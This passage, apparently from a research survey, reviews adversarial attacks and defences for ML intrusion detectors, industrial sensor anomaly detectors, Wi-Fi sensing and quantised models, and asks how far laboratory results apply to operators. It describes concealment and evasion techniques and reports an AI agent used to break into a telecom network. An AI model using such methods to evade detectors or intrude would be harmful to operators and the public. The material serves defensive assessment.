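| Filter with one detector per feature (Debicha and colleagues) | Classifier unchanged; filter's false alarms not included | Detection 49–64% → 63–74% | No |
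| Timing detector on packet images (*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks*) | 2 false alarms in 39,058 | 99.7% caught | No |

#### Adversarial training and regularisation

The two studies of adversarial training in the table tested very different attacks, which is why their results seem to contradict each other. Alatawi tested an ensemble against the same eight attack algorithms it had trained on. It stopped seven completely, and ZOO succeeded 27% of the time. Olukola and Rahimi trained on PGD examples, but their undefended ensemble already averaged 92.5% accuracy against gradient attacks. Most of the damage came from two simpler changes, random noise and a constant shift of every feature. The noise cut accuracy to 54.5%, and training on PGD examples did not help.

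Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, used the UNSW-NB15 dataset to test a regularisation defence against an attacker with white-box access to the defended model. The defence adds a penalty to the training loss to discourage the model's inner layers from reacting strongly to altered inputs.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
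|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| Adversarial, with layer regularisation | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

Even the best model did worse than a coin toss under attack. The PGD result may overstate robustness because the attack's ten steps of 0.01 were too short to search the full perturbation budget of 0.3.

The regularisation probably did not work as intended. It multiplies each layer's sensitivity by a weight that training can adjust, and lowering the weight always lowers the loss. By the end of training, both weights were about −19, so the penalty rewarded sensitive layers. The improvement over ordinary adversarial training may instead come from the extra classifiers attached to the inner layers, or from chance.

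#### Detecting altered traffic

Debicha and colleagues placed a filter in front of the classifier that combined the votes of 13 small detectors, one for each feature. The filter was trained on D2TC examples and tested only against them. In one case, with a different way of combining the votes, the detection rate fell from 50% to 39% after filtering. Filtering could not lower the detection rate if every removed flow counted as detected, so the rates after filtering probably cover only the flows the filter let through. The full system may stop more attacks than the table suggests, but its effect on benign traffic is unclear.

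Olukola and Rahimi's defence checks for uncertainty, unusual feature values and disagreement between models. It kept 94.4% accuracy against an attacker who knew the whole system, but the undefended ensemble scored 95.8% against the same attack, so the attack was too weak to test the defence.

The autoencoder study, from July 2026, presents a defense against PANDA, a 2024 attack designed to produce traffic an attacker could replay. Attempts to produce such traffic date back to at least 2019. PANDA turns 235 packets into a black-and-white image, with one row per packet and one column per bit. It uses FGSM to change only the 32 columns that record the gaps between packets, then converts the image back into packets.

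One of the study's two detectors measures how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls in those timing columns. It caught almost all altered images, but only about a quarter for two kinds of scan on a smart bulb. The other detector, a small autoencoder that reads only the timing bits, caught 98.6% of the altered traffic that the researchers had saved as packet files, with one false alarm in 1,342.

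Saving the traffic weakened the attack because it rounds each timestamp to a whole microsecond and keeps the packets in order. The reconstruction error returned almost to its original malicious level. PANDA's perturbation budget may be another reason. A change of 0.5 to a bit that is 0 or 1 either is clipped away by the attack or leaves the bit at 0.5, which no packet can contain. The image detector may therefore have flagged values that real traffic cannot produce, while the packet detector mostly caught traffic that no longer evaded the original intrusion detector.

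Both detectors also rely on the attacker changing only the timing. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detectors could change other header fields or the packet contents instead and leave the timing looking normal.

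## Findings for sensor classifiers and models on small devices

An attacker can feed false readings to a sensor model in three ways:

- They can alter stored readings, in the device's memory or in the database that supplies the model. This allows any value, and the attacker can study a whole recording before changing it.
- They can alter readings in transit, for example between a wristband and a phone. Each change has to be ready before the next reading is due, and the attacker usually controls only some of the sensors.
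- They can disturb the sensor itself by shaking it, heating it or sending it a radio signal. Encryption and signatures don't help here, because the sensor correctly reports what it measured.

Physical disturbance is the most restricted, because it has to pass through the sensor's electronics. A sensor that takes 50 readings a second can represent only movements slower than 25 cycles a second. A well-designed sensor filters out anything faster before it takes a reading. Without that filter, fast vibration shows up as a false slow movement, which an attacker could exploit.

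Software often smooths the readings as well, which limits the attacker to slow changes and leaves far fewer to choose from. For example, if the software averages each reading with the next one, changes of +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.2 in successive readings cancel out, but a steady change of +0.2 survives. This does not restrict an attacker who edits the readings after smoothing.

Physical laws also link sensor readings. If a tank with a base of 100 square metres takes in 50 cubic metres of water an hour and releases 30, its level must rise by 20 centimetres an hour. An attacker who fakes a constant level reading will contradict the flow meters unless they can alter a flow reading too.

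### Activity recognition from wearables

Software filters the signals from a wristband's accelerometer and gyroscope, cuts them into windows of equal length and passes each window to a classifier, which labels the wearer's activity. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, tested whether an attacker who owns one such system can fool another. The attacker had full access to their own model and data, but could only submit inputs to the target and see its outputs. Sah and Ghasemzadeh made the adversarial examples with FGSM, BIM, JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

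The two systems could differ in their learning algorithm, the people who supplied the data, the sensor's position on the body or the whole dataset. Untargeted examples transferred well in most cases. Targeted examples had success rates from 0% to 80%, and transfer fell sharply as the two systems' data became less similar. An attacker therefore needs less information to corrupt someone's activity record than to make rest register as a prescribed exercise.

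These attacks changed recorded data, so the results apply to an attacker with access to stored readings. Changing readings in transit would be harder because windows often overlap. If each window lasts two seconds and a new one starts every second, every reading belongs to two windows, at a different position in each. The attacker must choose a change that works in both windows before seeing the rest of the later one.

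Gravity is a useful check on whether an attack is physically possible. An accelerometer at rest measures about 9.8 metres per second squared, divided among its three axes. If some of that acceleration shifts from one axis to another, the device has turned, and the gyroscope should show the rotation. Turning the wristband changes both sensors' readings together, but standard attack algorithms treat each value as independent, so they can produce accelerometer readings that indicate a turn while the gyroscope shows none.

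### Anomaly detection on industrial sensors

In a water plant, programmable logic controllers read the sensors, run the pumps and report to a central control system. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who has already tampered with the process and alters these reports in transit to hide the tampering. They note that the attacker could also enter through the server that stores past readings.

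The detector is an autoencoder trained on data from normal operation. Its alarm threshold was set so that 99.5% of the training data fell below it. The researchers used two datasets. BATADAL contains simulated data for 43 variables, recorded every 15 minutes. WADI comes from a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore, with 82 sensors read every second.

They compared three ways to hide the tampering:

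- Replay sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier day.
- A white-box search finds the reading that the detector reconstructs worst, tries other values from its normal range, and repeats until the alarm stops or the search reaches its limit.
- A black-box attacker trains their own autoencoder on intercepted normal readings. It turns each abnormal set of readings into one that resembles normal operation, without any queries to the detector.

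The table shows the detector's recall, the share of abnormal time steps it flagged. An attacker with one controller could read every sensor but alter only those connected to that controller.

| Data | Sensors altered | No concealment | Replay | White-box search | Black-box autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | All | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL | One controller's | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
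| WADI | All | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI | One controller's | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replay needs no calculation and works best when the attacker controls every sensor. It hardly helps an attacker who controls only the sensors of one WADI controller, because the replayed values contradict the other sensors' readings. The white-box search avoids these contradictions, and it cut recall to 0.12 by altering only four of the 82 sensors. When the black-box attacker could read, as well as alter, only one controller's sensors, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI.

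The number of sensors an attacker must control for replay to work varied between tests. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay raises more alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors, which fits one set of BATADAL tests where replay worked only with 40 or more of the 43 variables. However, replay through a single BATADAL controller still lowered the detector's recall to 0.36, and on WADI replay began to help the attacker with only three sensors.

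The black-box attack needs little data. With 16 hours of normal WADI readings, 5% of the total, it reduced recall to 0.24, lower than with all the data. It takes about 5 milliseconds per set of readings. The white-box search took 0.60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so it probably sometimes finished too late for a sensor read every second.

Recall is measured over time steps rather than whole attacks, so at a recall of 0.12, ten minutes of tampering would still produce about 72 seconds of alarms, which an operator might notice. A live test on the WADI plant counted whole attacks. The detector caught four of the five attacks on the plant's equipment, but none when the researchers added either the white-box or the black-box concealment. The plant and the timing were real, but the researchers simulated the changes to the readings and gave the attacker control of all 62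 sensors in the test.

Physically disturbing the sensors would be harder in such a system, because each sensor would need its own disturbance and a pumping station may be kilometres from its reservoir. Ennaji and colleagues' 2026 timing attack, described earlier, does not solve this problem, because it targets detectors that read traffic statistics instead of process values.

### Recognising movement from Wi-Fi and radar

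Every Wi-Fi packet starts with a preamble, a signal that the receiver knows in advance. The receiver compares the preamble that arrives with the known one to estimate how the path changed the signal in each of many narrow frequency bands. These estimates are called channel state information (CSI). A person who walks or falls changes how the signal reflects, and a classifier can learn the resulting patterns in the CSI. *SecureSense* (2022) describes a system in which each packet provides 342 values, one for each of 114 frequency bands on each of three antenna pairs.

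#### Altering the stored estimates

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, altered the channel estimates after the device had extracted them and before the model read them. They attacked five kinds of neural network, with limits on perturbation size ranging from 1% to 56% of the signal's norm. They then repeated the attacks with constraints that smoothed each perturbation over time and across neighbouring frequencies, and matched it to how the antennas' signals vary together.

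The table gives average success rates, in percent, against activity recognition. The universal perturbation row uses a single budget of 32%, while the other rows average over all four budgets.

| Attack | Laboratory data | With constraints | Data from homes and offices | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5 | 27.1 | 75.4 | 19.3 |
| Transfer from another network | 8.8 | 3.5 | 14.4 | 5.0 |
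| Universal perturbation | 59.1 | 30.3 | 72.3 | 20.5 |

Physical constraints reduced the white-box attacks' success rates by half to three quarters. The constraints only approximate a radio channel, and the researchers transmitted no signals, so the remaining success rates do not measure how well a real radio attack would work.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes also conclude that simple networks resist attacks better than complex ones. On the laboratory data, white-box attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time against a multilayer perceptron, the simplest design, and 60.6% of the time against a transformer. However, examples made for other networks fooled the perceptron 7.5% of the time, and universal perturbations fooled it 34.3% of the time. Because both rates are higher than the white-box rate, the white-box attack probably missed perturbations that work, perhaps because of gradient masking.

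Models that identify people by their walk appeared much safer than activity models, but attacks on them had to produce a chosen wrong identity, while any wrong activity counted as a success against the activity models. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the task and how much from the attacker's goal.

#### Altering the radio signal

In *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection*, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues (2026) built a physical attack that protects the people being watched. Their system, GRAW, runs on the router and changes the packet preamble so that a device secretly monitoring movement gets misleading channel estimates. It leaves the packet's data unchanged.

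The router has no access to the spy's model, the model's input or the start time of its input window, so GRAW first trains a surrogate on past recordings and uses it to calculate perturbations for whole activities. A second network then learns to imitate those perturbations from only the last five channel estimates, which lets it run during the activity. GRAW needs training examples of the same activities. In the planned use, occupants also switch GRAW on and share the timing of their activities.

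One preamble reaches all of the receiver's antennas, so the router cannot change the channel strength at each antenna independently. If the channel strengths at two antennas are 1.0 and 0.5, the router can raise both by 20%, to 1.2 and 0.6, but cannot raise one and lower the other. If the ideal changes are +0.2 and −0.1, the closest it can get is +0.12 and +0.06. In tests on recorded data, this restriction raised the perturbation strength GRAW needed by less than 2 dB.

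The researchers also transmitted the altered preambles between two software-defined radios, each with two antennas. A perturbation at −4 dB, about 63% of the preamble's amplitude, cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half, while 99.7% of packets still arrived intact. At −3 dB, 96.3% of packets arrived intact. The perturbation had to reach −2 dB to reduce the classifier to guessing. The link could tolerate that strength when both antennas carried the same data, which is slower than sending different data on each.

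This is strong evidence that a physical attack on Wi-Fi sensing can work, but the perturbations were large, exceeding the maximum allowed in Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's tests. The comparison methods also did not include random changes of the same strength. Ordinary Wi-Fi chips do not let software alter the preamble, so a manufacturer would have to build GRAW in.

A malicious router could use the same method against a fall alarm. On recorded data, a perturbation at −3 dB cut one model's accuracy on falls to almost zero but reduced its accuracy on running much less. Accuracy averaged over all activities would hide the drop for falls, which is the more dangerous failure.

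#### Radar

Radar also measures movement, using the distance and speed of a reflecting body. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) cites a 2020 study of attacks on activity recognition from Doppler signals, the frequency shifts that movement causes. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues class a 2023 universal attack on millimetre-wave radar as digital, meaning the attacker needs direct access to the classifier's input. A physical attack would also have to keep distance and speed consistent. For example, a hand that appears to approach at one metre per second for half a second must end up half a metre closer.

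### What happens when a model shrinks

Small devices often run models on microcontrollers, cheap chips with little memory. Quantisation makes a model fit by storing its numbers as integers, usually 8-bit or 16-bit, instead of 32-bit decimals. Eight bits allow only 256 levels, so nearby values are rounded to the same level.

If a temperature input covers 0 to 51 degrees in steps of 0.2, a reading of 20.05 rounds to 20.0. An attacker who adds 0.04 has no effect, because 20.09 also rounds to 20.0. Adding 0.06 gives 20.11, which rounds to 20.2, so the model's input changes by 0.2, more than three times what the attacker added.

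Rounding also causes errors in attacks that estimate a gradient by trying nearby values. If values are rounded to the nearest 0.2, trying 0.04 above and below 20.05 gives 20.0 both times, so the estimated slope is zero. Trying 0.002 above and below 20.1 gives 20.2 and 20.0, so the estimated slope is 50 times the true value.

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, tested these effects on three image models designed for microcontrollers, using a real microcontroller board. The attacks altered digital image files and did not go through a camera. The table shows how accurately each version of one model classified adversarial examples made against the full-precision version. Before the attacks, all versions were about 88% accurate. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including two versions of PGD.

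| Attack on the full-precision model | Average size of change | Full precision | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 6.6% | 46.1% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, Euclidean norm | 0.08 | 0% | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| Boundary Attack | 0.19 | 7.7% | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| AutoAttack | 0.17 | 7.1% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, maximum norm | 0.26 | 0% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

Some examples therefore transfer almost perfectly, while others hardly transfer at all. DeepFool, Boundary Attack and the Euclidean Carlini-Wagner attack produce examples close to the decision boundary, where rounding can push them back to the correct side. The maximum-norm Carlini-Wagner attack also searches for small changes, but here its changes were about three times as large as those of the Euclidean version.

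Costa and Pinto argue that quantisation moves inputs further from the decision boundary, based partly on their finding that direct attacks on 8-bit models needed larger changes. Their transfer results suggest another explanation, that the direct attacks missed much smaller changes that would have worked. Boundary Attack needed an average change of 1.38 when it attacked one 8-bit model directly, but AutoAttack examples transferred from another model fooled the same 8-bit model with changes of about 0.17.

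Running Square Attack directly on the 8-bit model also overstated the model's robustness. Accuracy was 82.3% under the direct attack, but 29.9% on examples generated against the full-precision version. An assessor should therefore test the quantised model both with direct attacks and with examples generated against the full-precision version.

### Defences that fit small devices

Adversarial training suits small devices because all the extra work happens before deployment. For the 8-bit version of the model in the table, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.5% to 81.8% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 9.8% to 73.2%. The maximum-norm Carlini-Wagner attack, which can make larger changes, still reduced accuracy to 18%, but it needed an average change of 0.66, up from 0.26.

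Cleaning the input takes more computing resources. Feature squeezing reduces the image's colour depth, smooths it and compares the model's outputs before and after, so the model has to run twice. Pixel Defend passes the image through a separate generative network, which was so demanding to run that Costa and Pinto could test it only on their smallest images. Both methods worked well against small perturbations and less well against large ones.

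Randomised smoothing is slower still. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes estimate that one decision on a small device takes 1.12 milliseconds with their perceptron and 446 milliseconds with LeNet, a small convolutional network. With the 220 runs per decision that Li used for certified intrusion detection, the perceptron would take about a quarter of a second and LeNet about 98 seconds. The perceptron is faster but needs more storage, 43 megabytes compared with LeNet's 12. Quantising to 8 bits cuts each to about a quarter of its size, which is still more than most microcontrollers can hold.

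Activity recognition also remained vulnerable with these defences. When the attacker could change the signal by up to 32% of its norm, adversarial training left average accuracy at 36% on the laboratory data and 9% on the data from homes and offices. Smoothing left it at 29% and 23%. Smoothing also certified 82% of the laboratory inputs, but the certificates cover smaller changes than the attack used, which is why this figure can exceed the 29% accuracy under attack.

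GRAW is light enough to run on an ordinary router. Each update took 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds available, and its neural network occupies 0.7 to 1.3 megabytes. The researchers estimate its power use at 0.1 watts in one part of the paper and 11 milliwatts in another. Their count of 220,000 operations per update, at 50 updates a second, supports the lower figure, which is about a thousandth of a typical router's maximum power.

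Authenticating every industrial sensor reading would stop changes in transit, whatever model the plant uses, but Erba and colleagues point out that many plants have decades-old equipment that cannot do this. Checking that a tank's level agrees with its flow meters takes only a few calculations and needs no new sensors, so an operator could add this check in the control room.

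## How far laboratory results apply to operational networks

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far on datasets, simulators and testbeds. How much the results matter to an operator depends on which models its network uses, what surrounds them, and how closely the laboratory setup resembled that network.

### What operators run commercially

Operators use machine learning most visibly to detect fraud and handle faults. In 2024, the Swedish operator Tele2 was introducing a system to detect spoofed calls and fraudulent text messages, according to Mobile World Live's *Tele2 develops AI to tackle soaring fraud attempts*. Mavenir (2026), which sells mobile network software, says more than 70 large operators use its security products, but that figure covers its existing range, not only products with learned models.

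T-Mobile uses AI to adjust antennas automatically when nearby sites fail. AT&T uses it to analyse trouble tickets and sometimes to carry out the repair, CNA's *AT&T, T-Mobile tighten AI guardrails as autonomous networks remain years away* reported in October 2026. AT&T's chief technology officer said that handing entire networks to AI was still "years away" because people still have to solve the complex problems.

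The attack studies described above concentrated on intrusion detectors, radio models and Open RAN applications. None targeted fraud detection, ticket handling or outage recovery, whose commercial use is more certain. Villa and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that more than 30 operators had committed to Open RAN and that pilot deployments were emerging. Published work on neural receivers has only reached field tests. RCR Wireless' *Powering security, but posing new risks* (2025) reports that operators already use AI to detect intrusions, but only that AI can scan IoT devices for signs of compromise.

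### Known incidents

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an adversarial-example attack on a live 5G or IoT network. Reported attacks on operators use other methods. The security company Kaspersky listed espionage, compromised suppliers and floods of traffic for 2025, according to Bizcommunity's *Telecom operators face escalating cyber risks from AI and satellites*. A Nokia report for 2026 counts 35 major incidents worldwide, including nationwide outages and the theft of tens of millions of subscriber records, according to Webtekno's *Vardır Bir Bildikleri* (2026).

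Attackers may not bother to disguise their traffic with adversarial examples if it already gets through without them. Nokia found that in one network it examined, 95% of denial-of-service traffic came from the hijacked devices of the operator's own subscribers, and the operator stopped almost none of it.

The lack of confirmed cases is only moderate evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful evasion raises no alarm. An investigator who later finds the missed traffic may also attribute the miss to an ordinary detector error.

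### Where the laboratory and the network differ

A laboratory result may overstate or understate how often an attack would succeed in an operational network. Several of the differences between the two settings make success more likely in some respects and less likely in others.

#### Flawed datasets

Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, manually examined seven widely cited datasets of attack traffic. Six of them, including BoT-IoT, ToN-IoT and UNSW-NB15, were used in adversarial-attack studies described earlier. All seven had questionable characteristics, such as attacks on closed ports, millions of near-duplicate flows, and values that reveal the label.

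In CIC-IDS2017, every denial-of-service attack requests the same default web page, so in 97% of these flows the server's replies total about 11,595 bytes, a size found in no benign flow. Flood and colleagues used a random forest with three simple features to match a published neural network that reads 100 values per flow.

In the UNSW-NB15 dataset, the protocol and the time-to-live value (a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through) separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. This results from the design of the testbed, not the nature of the attacks. Without access to the model, Flood and colleagues changed every malicious flow to UDP, adjusted the related timing value and gave the flow a benign time-to-live value. They also tested the constrained version of JSMA that Sheatsley and colleagues had developed.

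| Target | Constrained JSMA | Simple change |
|---|---|---|
| The network whose gradients the attacker used | 100% | 100% |
| Other neural networks | 79% | 100% |
| Decision tree | 17% | 100% |

The attack success rates from this dataset are a poor guide to attacks on a real network. They can greatly overstate the risk, because real traffic may not contain such a telltale feature. They can also understate it if the assessor does not let the attacker change that feature. For example, a detector that relies on the time-to-live value will look robust if the assessor keeps that value fixed, although a real attacker can set it when sending a packet.

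*Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* reports further errors in CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, including wrong labels and miscalculated features. A corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 is still easy to classify, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* reports 99.5% accuracy on it for a network with one hidden layer and only 12 features. Newer datasets exist, but Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) found in *Network Intrusion Datasets* that many remain largely unknown and unanalysed.

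Laboratory tests also exaggerate vulnerability when their attacks ignore the rules of real traffic. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, altered flow records and then repaired any values that broke protocol rules. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the repair lowered the success rate of PGD from 74.6% to 58.8% and that of FGSM from 63.7% to 51.5%. Zaro's tests suggest that the success rate would probably fall less if the attacker searched only among valid records.

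#### Training and test data that are too alike

When near-duplicates of the same flow appear in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by memorizing them. Its accuracy on clean data then overstates how well it would perform on new traffic. The guidelines of Manca and colleagues therefore call for training and test data from separate sessions.

Laboratory tests exaggerate the danger of transfer attacks when the surrogate and the detector are trained on similar data. In the D2TC tests, for example, both learned from the same dataset, an advantage that a real outsider would rarely have.

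#### Sites unlike the simulator

Four field studies from 2026 measured how neural receivers cope with real places. None of them attacked the receivers.

*Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements* (Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues, 2026) uses signals recorded from commercial phones on a 5G testbed in Zurich, in a laboratory and on an office floor. The researchers took a receiver trained on simulated channels, trained it further on some of the recordings and tested it on others. They returned to the same places about seven months later and also tested other types of receiver for *On the Impact of Site-Specific Training for a Real-World 5G NR System* (Wiesmayr, Baytekin and colleagues, 2026).

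For *Cross-Site Transfer and Spatial Forgetting in OTA-Trained Neural Receivers* (2026), Luostari, Korpi and colleagues recorded signals at eight outdoor sites. They kept the most unusual site, an industrial area of steel halls measured from a moving vehicle, out of training to see how receivers trained elsewhere would perform there. For *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver* (2026), Chen, Yao and colleagues scanned a corridor, simulated how radio waves travel through it, trained a receiver on that simulation and used the receiver for live transmissions.

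| Study | Place | Effect of adapting the receiver to the site |
|---|---|---|
| Baytekin and colleagues | Laboratory | Failed blocks fell by about half |
| Wiesmayr and colleagues (small, partly conventional receiver) | Laboratory; office floor | Failed blocks fell from 35% to 24%; from 46% to 24% |
| Luostari and colleagues | Industrial site | The receiver needed 0.4 to 0.6 dB less signal |
| Chen and colleagues | Corridor corner without line of sight | Data rate was 16.2 Mb/s, against 2.4 Mb/s with standard simulated channels |

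The effect of an unfamiliar site therefore ranges from a loss of a fraction of a decibel to a nearly useless link. In Luostari and colleagues' test, the receiver trained only on simulations still beat a simple conventional receiver by at least 1.6 dB at the industrial site. In the corridor, the receiver trained on standard channels did worse than the conventional one at the corner (2.4 against 4.1 Mb/s) and delivered no data at the most difficult position. Chen and colleagues' two neural receivers probably differed in training procedure as well as training data, so the site may not explain the whole gap.

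Conventional receivers have the same problem. Some use statistics about how the channel usually behaves. When Wiesmayr and colleagues took these statistics from a simulator, one conventional receiver did worse than it did with no statistics. Using statistics from the actual site instead reduced its share of failed blocks by 72 percentage points.

Simulated results thus overstate clean performance. Whether operational conditions make attacks easier or harder is unknown. A receiver that struggles with an unfamiliar channel has less margin for error, so a weaker perturbation might be enough to spoil a block. But if operators adapt receivers to each site, a perturbation calculated on the published version may transfer less well. Saini and colleagues measured an 8.5 dB advantage for their best attack over noise, which is much larger than most of the site effects in the table. Repeating their attack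 on a receiver before and after site training would test the effect directly.

#### Traffic and surroundings that change

In June 2026, the Zurich receivers trained on recordings from November 2025 made more errors than those trained on fresh recordings, but fewer than those with no site training. Wiesmayr and colleagues conclude that operators should keep training receivers after deployment.

Intrusion detectors also need retraining as traffic changes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* argues that evasion is least practical against detectors that keep changing. A surrogate or a universal perturbation can go out of date when the operator updates the model, so testing a fixed model overstates the risk from attacks that take weeks to prepare. It also understates the risk of poisoning, because a fixed model never learns from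 the attacker's traffic.

The effect of drift is hard to study with flawed data. Flood and colleagues found that a leading method for detecting changes in traffic performed worse after they corrected problems in its test data.

#### Rules, fallbacks and people around the model

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, point out that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is part of a larger pipeline. Other parts of that pipeline may stop an attack that fools the model. If 80% of attacks fool a classifier and a separate rule catches half of those, 40% get through, so testing the classifier alone would overstate the risk.

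A pipeline can also make one model's error more serious. Gmail checks attachments for malicious software in stages. A fast scanner looks for known threats, a model called Magika helps identify the file type, and the file then goes to a scanner for that type. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) changed 13 bytes in malicious files and made Magika misidentify them in 90% of cases. A misidentified file goes to the wrong scanner, so the attacker does not have to evade the right one. Nasr and colleagues confirmed with Gmail's staff that some files could get through the entire system, but the 90% figure is for Magika alone.

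A model's output can determine which rules or checks a network applies next. For example, a device classifier's label may determine which access rules apply to a new device. If later checks depend on that label, testing the classifier alone understates the risk, because a wrong label can also affect those checks.

Human checks help only where people see the decision before it takes effect, and people have little chance to stop an xApp that acts within a second. Kaspersky warns that automated network management can act on corrupted data and magnify mistakes.

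#### Closed equipment

Operators and vendors rarely let outsiders test their systems. Villa and colleagues compared the threats in Open RAN specifications with published experiments. They found that the distributed unit, the management system and the cloud platform that hosts the network software each had dozens of specified threats but little or no experimental testing.

Laboratory results can overstate or understate the vulnerability of operational networks. White-box studies assume the attacker has knowledge of the model that outsiders cannot get from closed equipment, so they overstate the risk from outsiders. But closed equipment may have weaknesses that public prototypes lack, and only the vendor can look for them.

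Some operators accept outside tests of their language models. TelecomTV's *What's up with… Open Telco AI, Telus, Veon* reports that the mobile industry association GSMA co-hosted a "red team" challenge in early 2026, in which testers tried to cause failures in models from companies including SK Telecom, LG Uplus and AT&T. A similar challenge for intrusion detectors or RIC applications would provide evidence that tests on datasets cannot.

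### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples.

In slides presented in 2023, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and finding no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and the tricks they found among the rest had been known for decades.

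Facebook's spam detection system passes activity through several layers of learned models and other checks. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, such as repeated queries. The system does not respond immediately, so an attacker cannot easily tell what caused a block.

They argue mainly that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, whereas researchers usually measure an attack's effort by counting queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and was the last to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing pages, so query counts missed much of the effort, which was human time and expertise. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

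Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" on whether real attackers compute gradients. They ask for realistic cost estimates, threat models that cover the whole system, more cooperation between companies and universities, and published code. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) supports part of this criticism. It argues that reviewers hold defences to a strict standard but accept attack papers that only hint at real exploitation. For intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense* calls white-box access highly unrealistic. It also offers a defence that adds almost no overhead. Across about 2,200 configurations, networks with fewer layers, fewer features and ReLU activation were generally harder to fool, and one such simple design did better than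 deeper networks with adversarial training. The study tested only FGSM, BIM and PGD, so a label-based attack could still find weaknesses that these three missed.

In the strongest reply to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, Nasr and colleagues describe an attack on Gmail in which computing gradients was easier than disguising the malicious software from a specialised scanner. Google had published the Magika model, and Gmail used the same parameters, so anyone could run a white-box attack on their own computer. The researchers had permission and sent files only to themselves. Their work shows that a gradient attack can be practical against a commercial service, but not that criminals use one.

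Google has since deployed the defence that came out of this work. Against the defended model, even an attacker with extensive resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The defence also keeps some information secret, so the published model no longer gives an attacker an exact copy.

This evidence supports Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues on what attackers have been seen to do, but not the stronger conclusion that gradient attacks are irrelevant. Those attacks take much less effort when the operator uses a public model. Mobile network operators could do so, since researchers publish receiver software and Open RAN has open-source applications. Where models stay private, the myopic attacker still describes an outsider better than the white-box attacker does.

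### Whether AI agents lower the cost

AI agents have made ordinary break-ins easier. Amar Ujala's *दो हफ्ते तक टेलीकॉम में घुसा रहा AI एजेंट* (2026) describes an agent built on a DeepSeek model that attacked a European telecom company for more than two weeks. It got in through a Cisco software flaw that already had a fix. A person had built the framework and gave short instructions. The agent scanned the network, looked for weaknesses and changed its approach when blocked. The account doesn't mention adversarial examples.

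Webtekno reports that the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities added 102,479 entries between 1 January and 22 November 2026, up from 48,150 in all of 2025, partly because of AI-assisted research.

These developments could make adversarial attacks easier or less necessary. An agent that breaks into an operator's systems might copy a model, giving the attacker white-box access. It could also supply some of the expertise that accounted for much of the effort in the phishing contest. But if agents also make ordinary break-ins easier, attackers have less need to fool a model. The net effect is unknown because neither the break-in nor the vulnerability count shows how much effort an adversarial example takes.

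Villa and colleagues used a language model to extract attacks, defences and affected components from 35 papers on Open RAN security. This took 65 minutes, compared with about 15 hours by hand. The extracted information helps an assessor list possible threats, an early step in an assessment, but someone still has to build the test, run the attacks and check that the altered traffic works.

### What rules and guidance require

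The O-RAN Alliance turned its security group into a full working group in 2022. The group publishes a threat model that lists risks to the RICs, the management system and the open interfaces. It gives each threat a severity score, but the score does not measure how well a particular machine-learning model resists attack. The group also promotes "zero trust", the principle that no component should trust another just because both are inside the network. Villa and colleagues note that government reports have criticised the lack of concrete protections for AI components.

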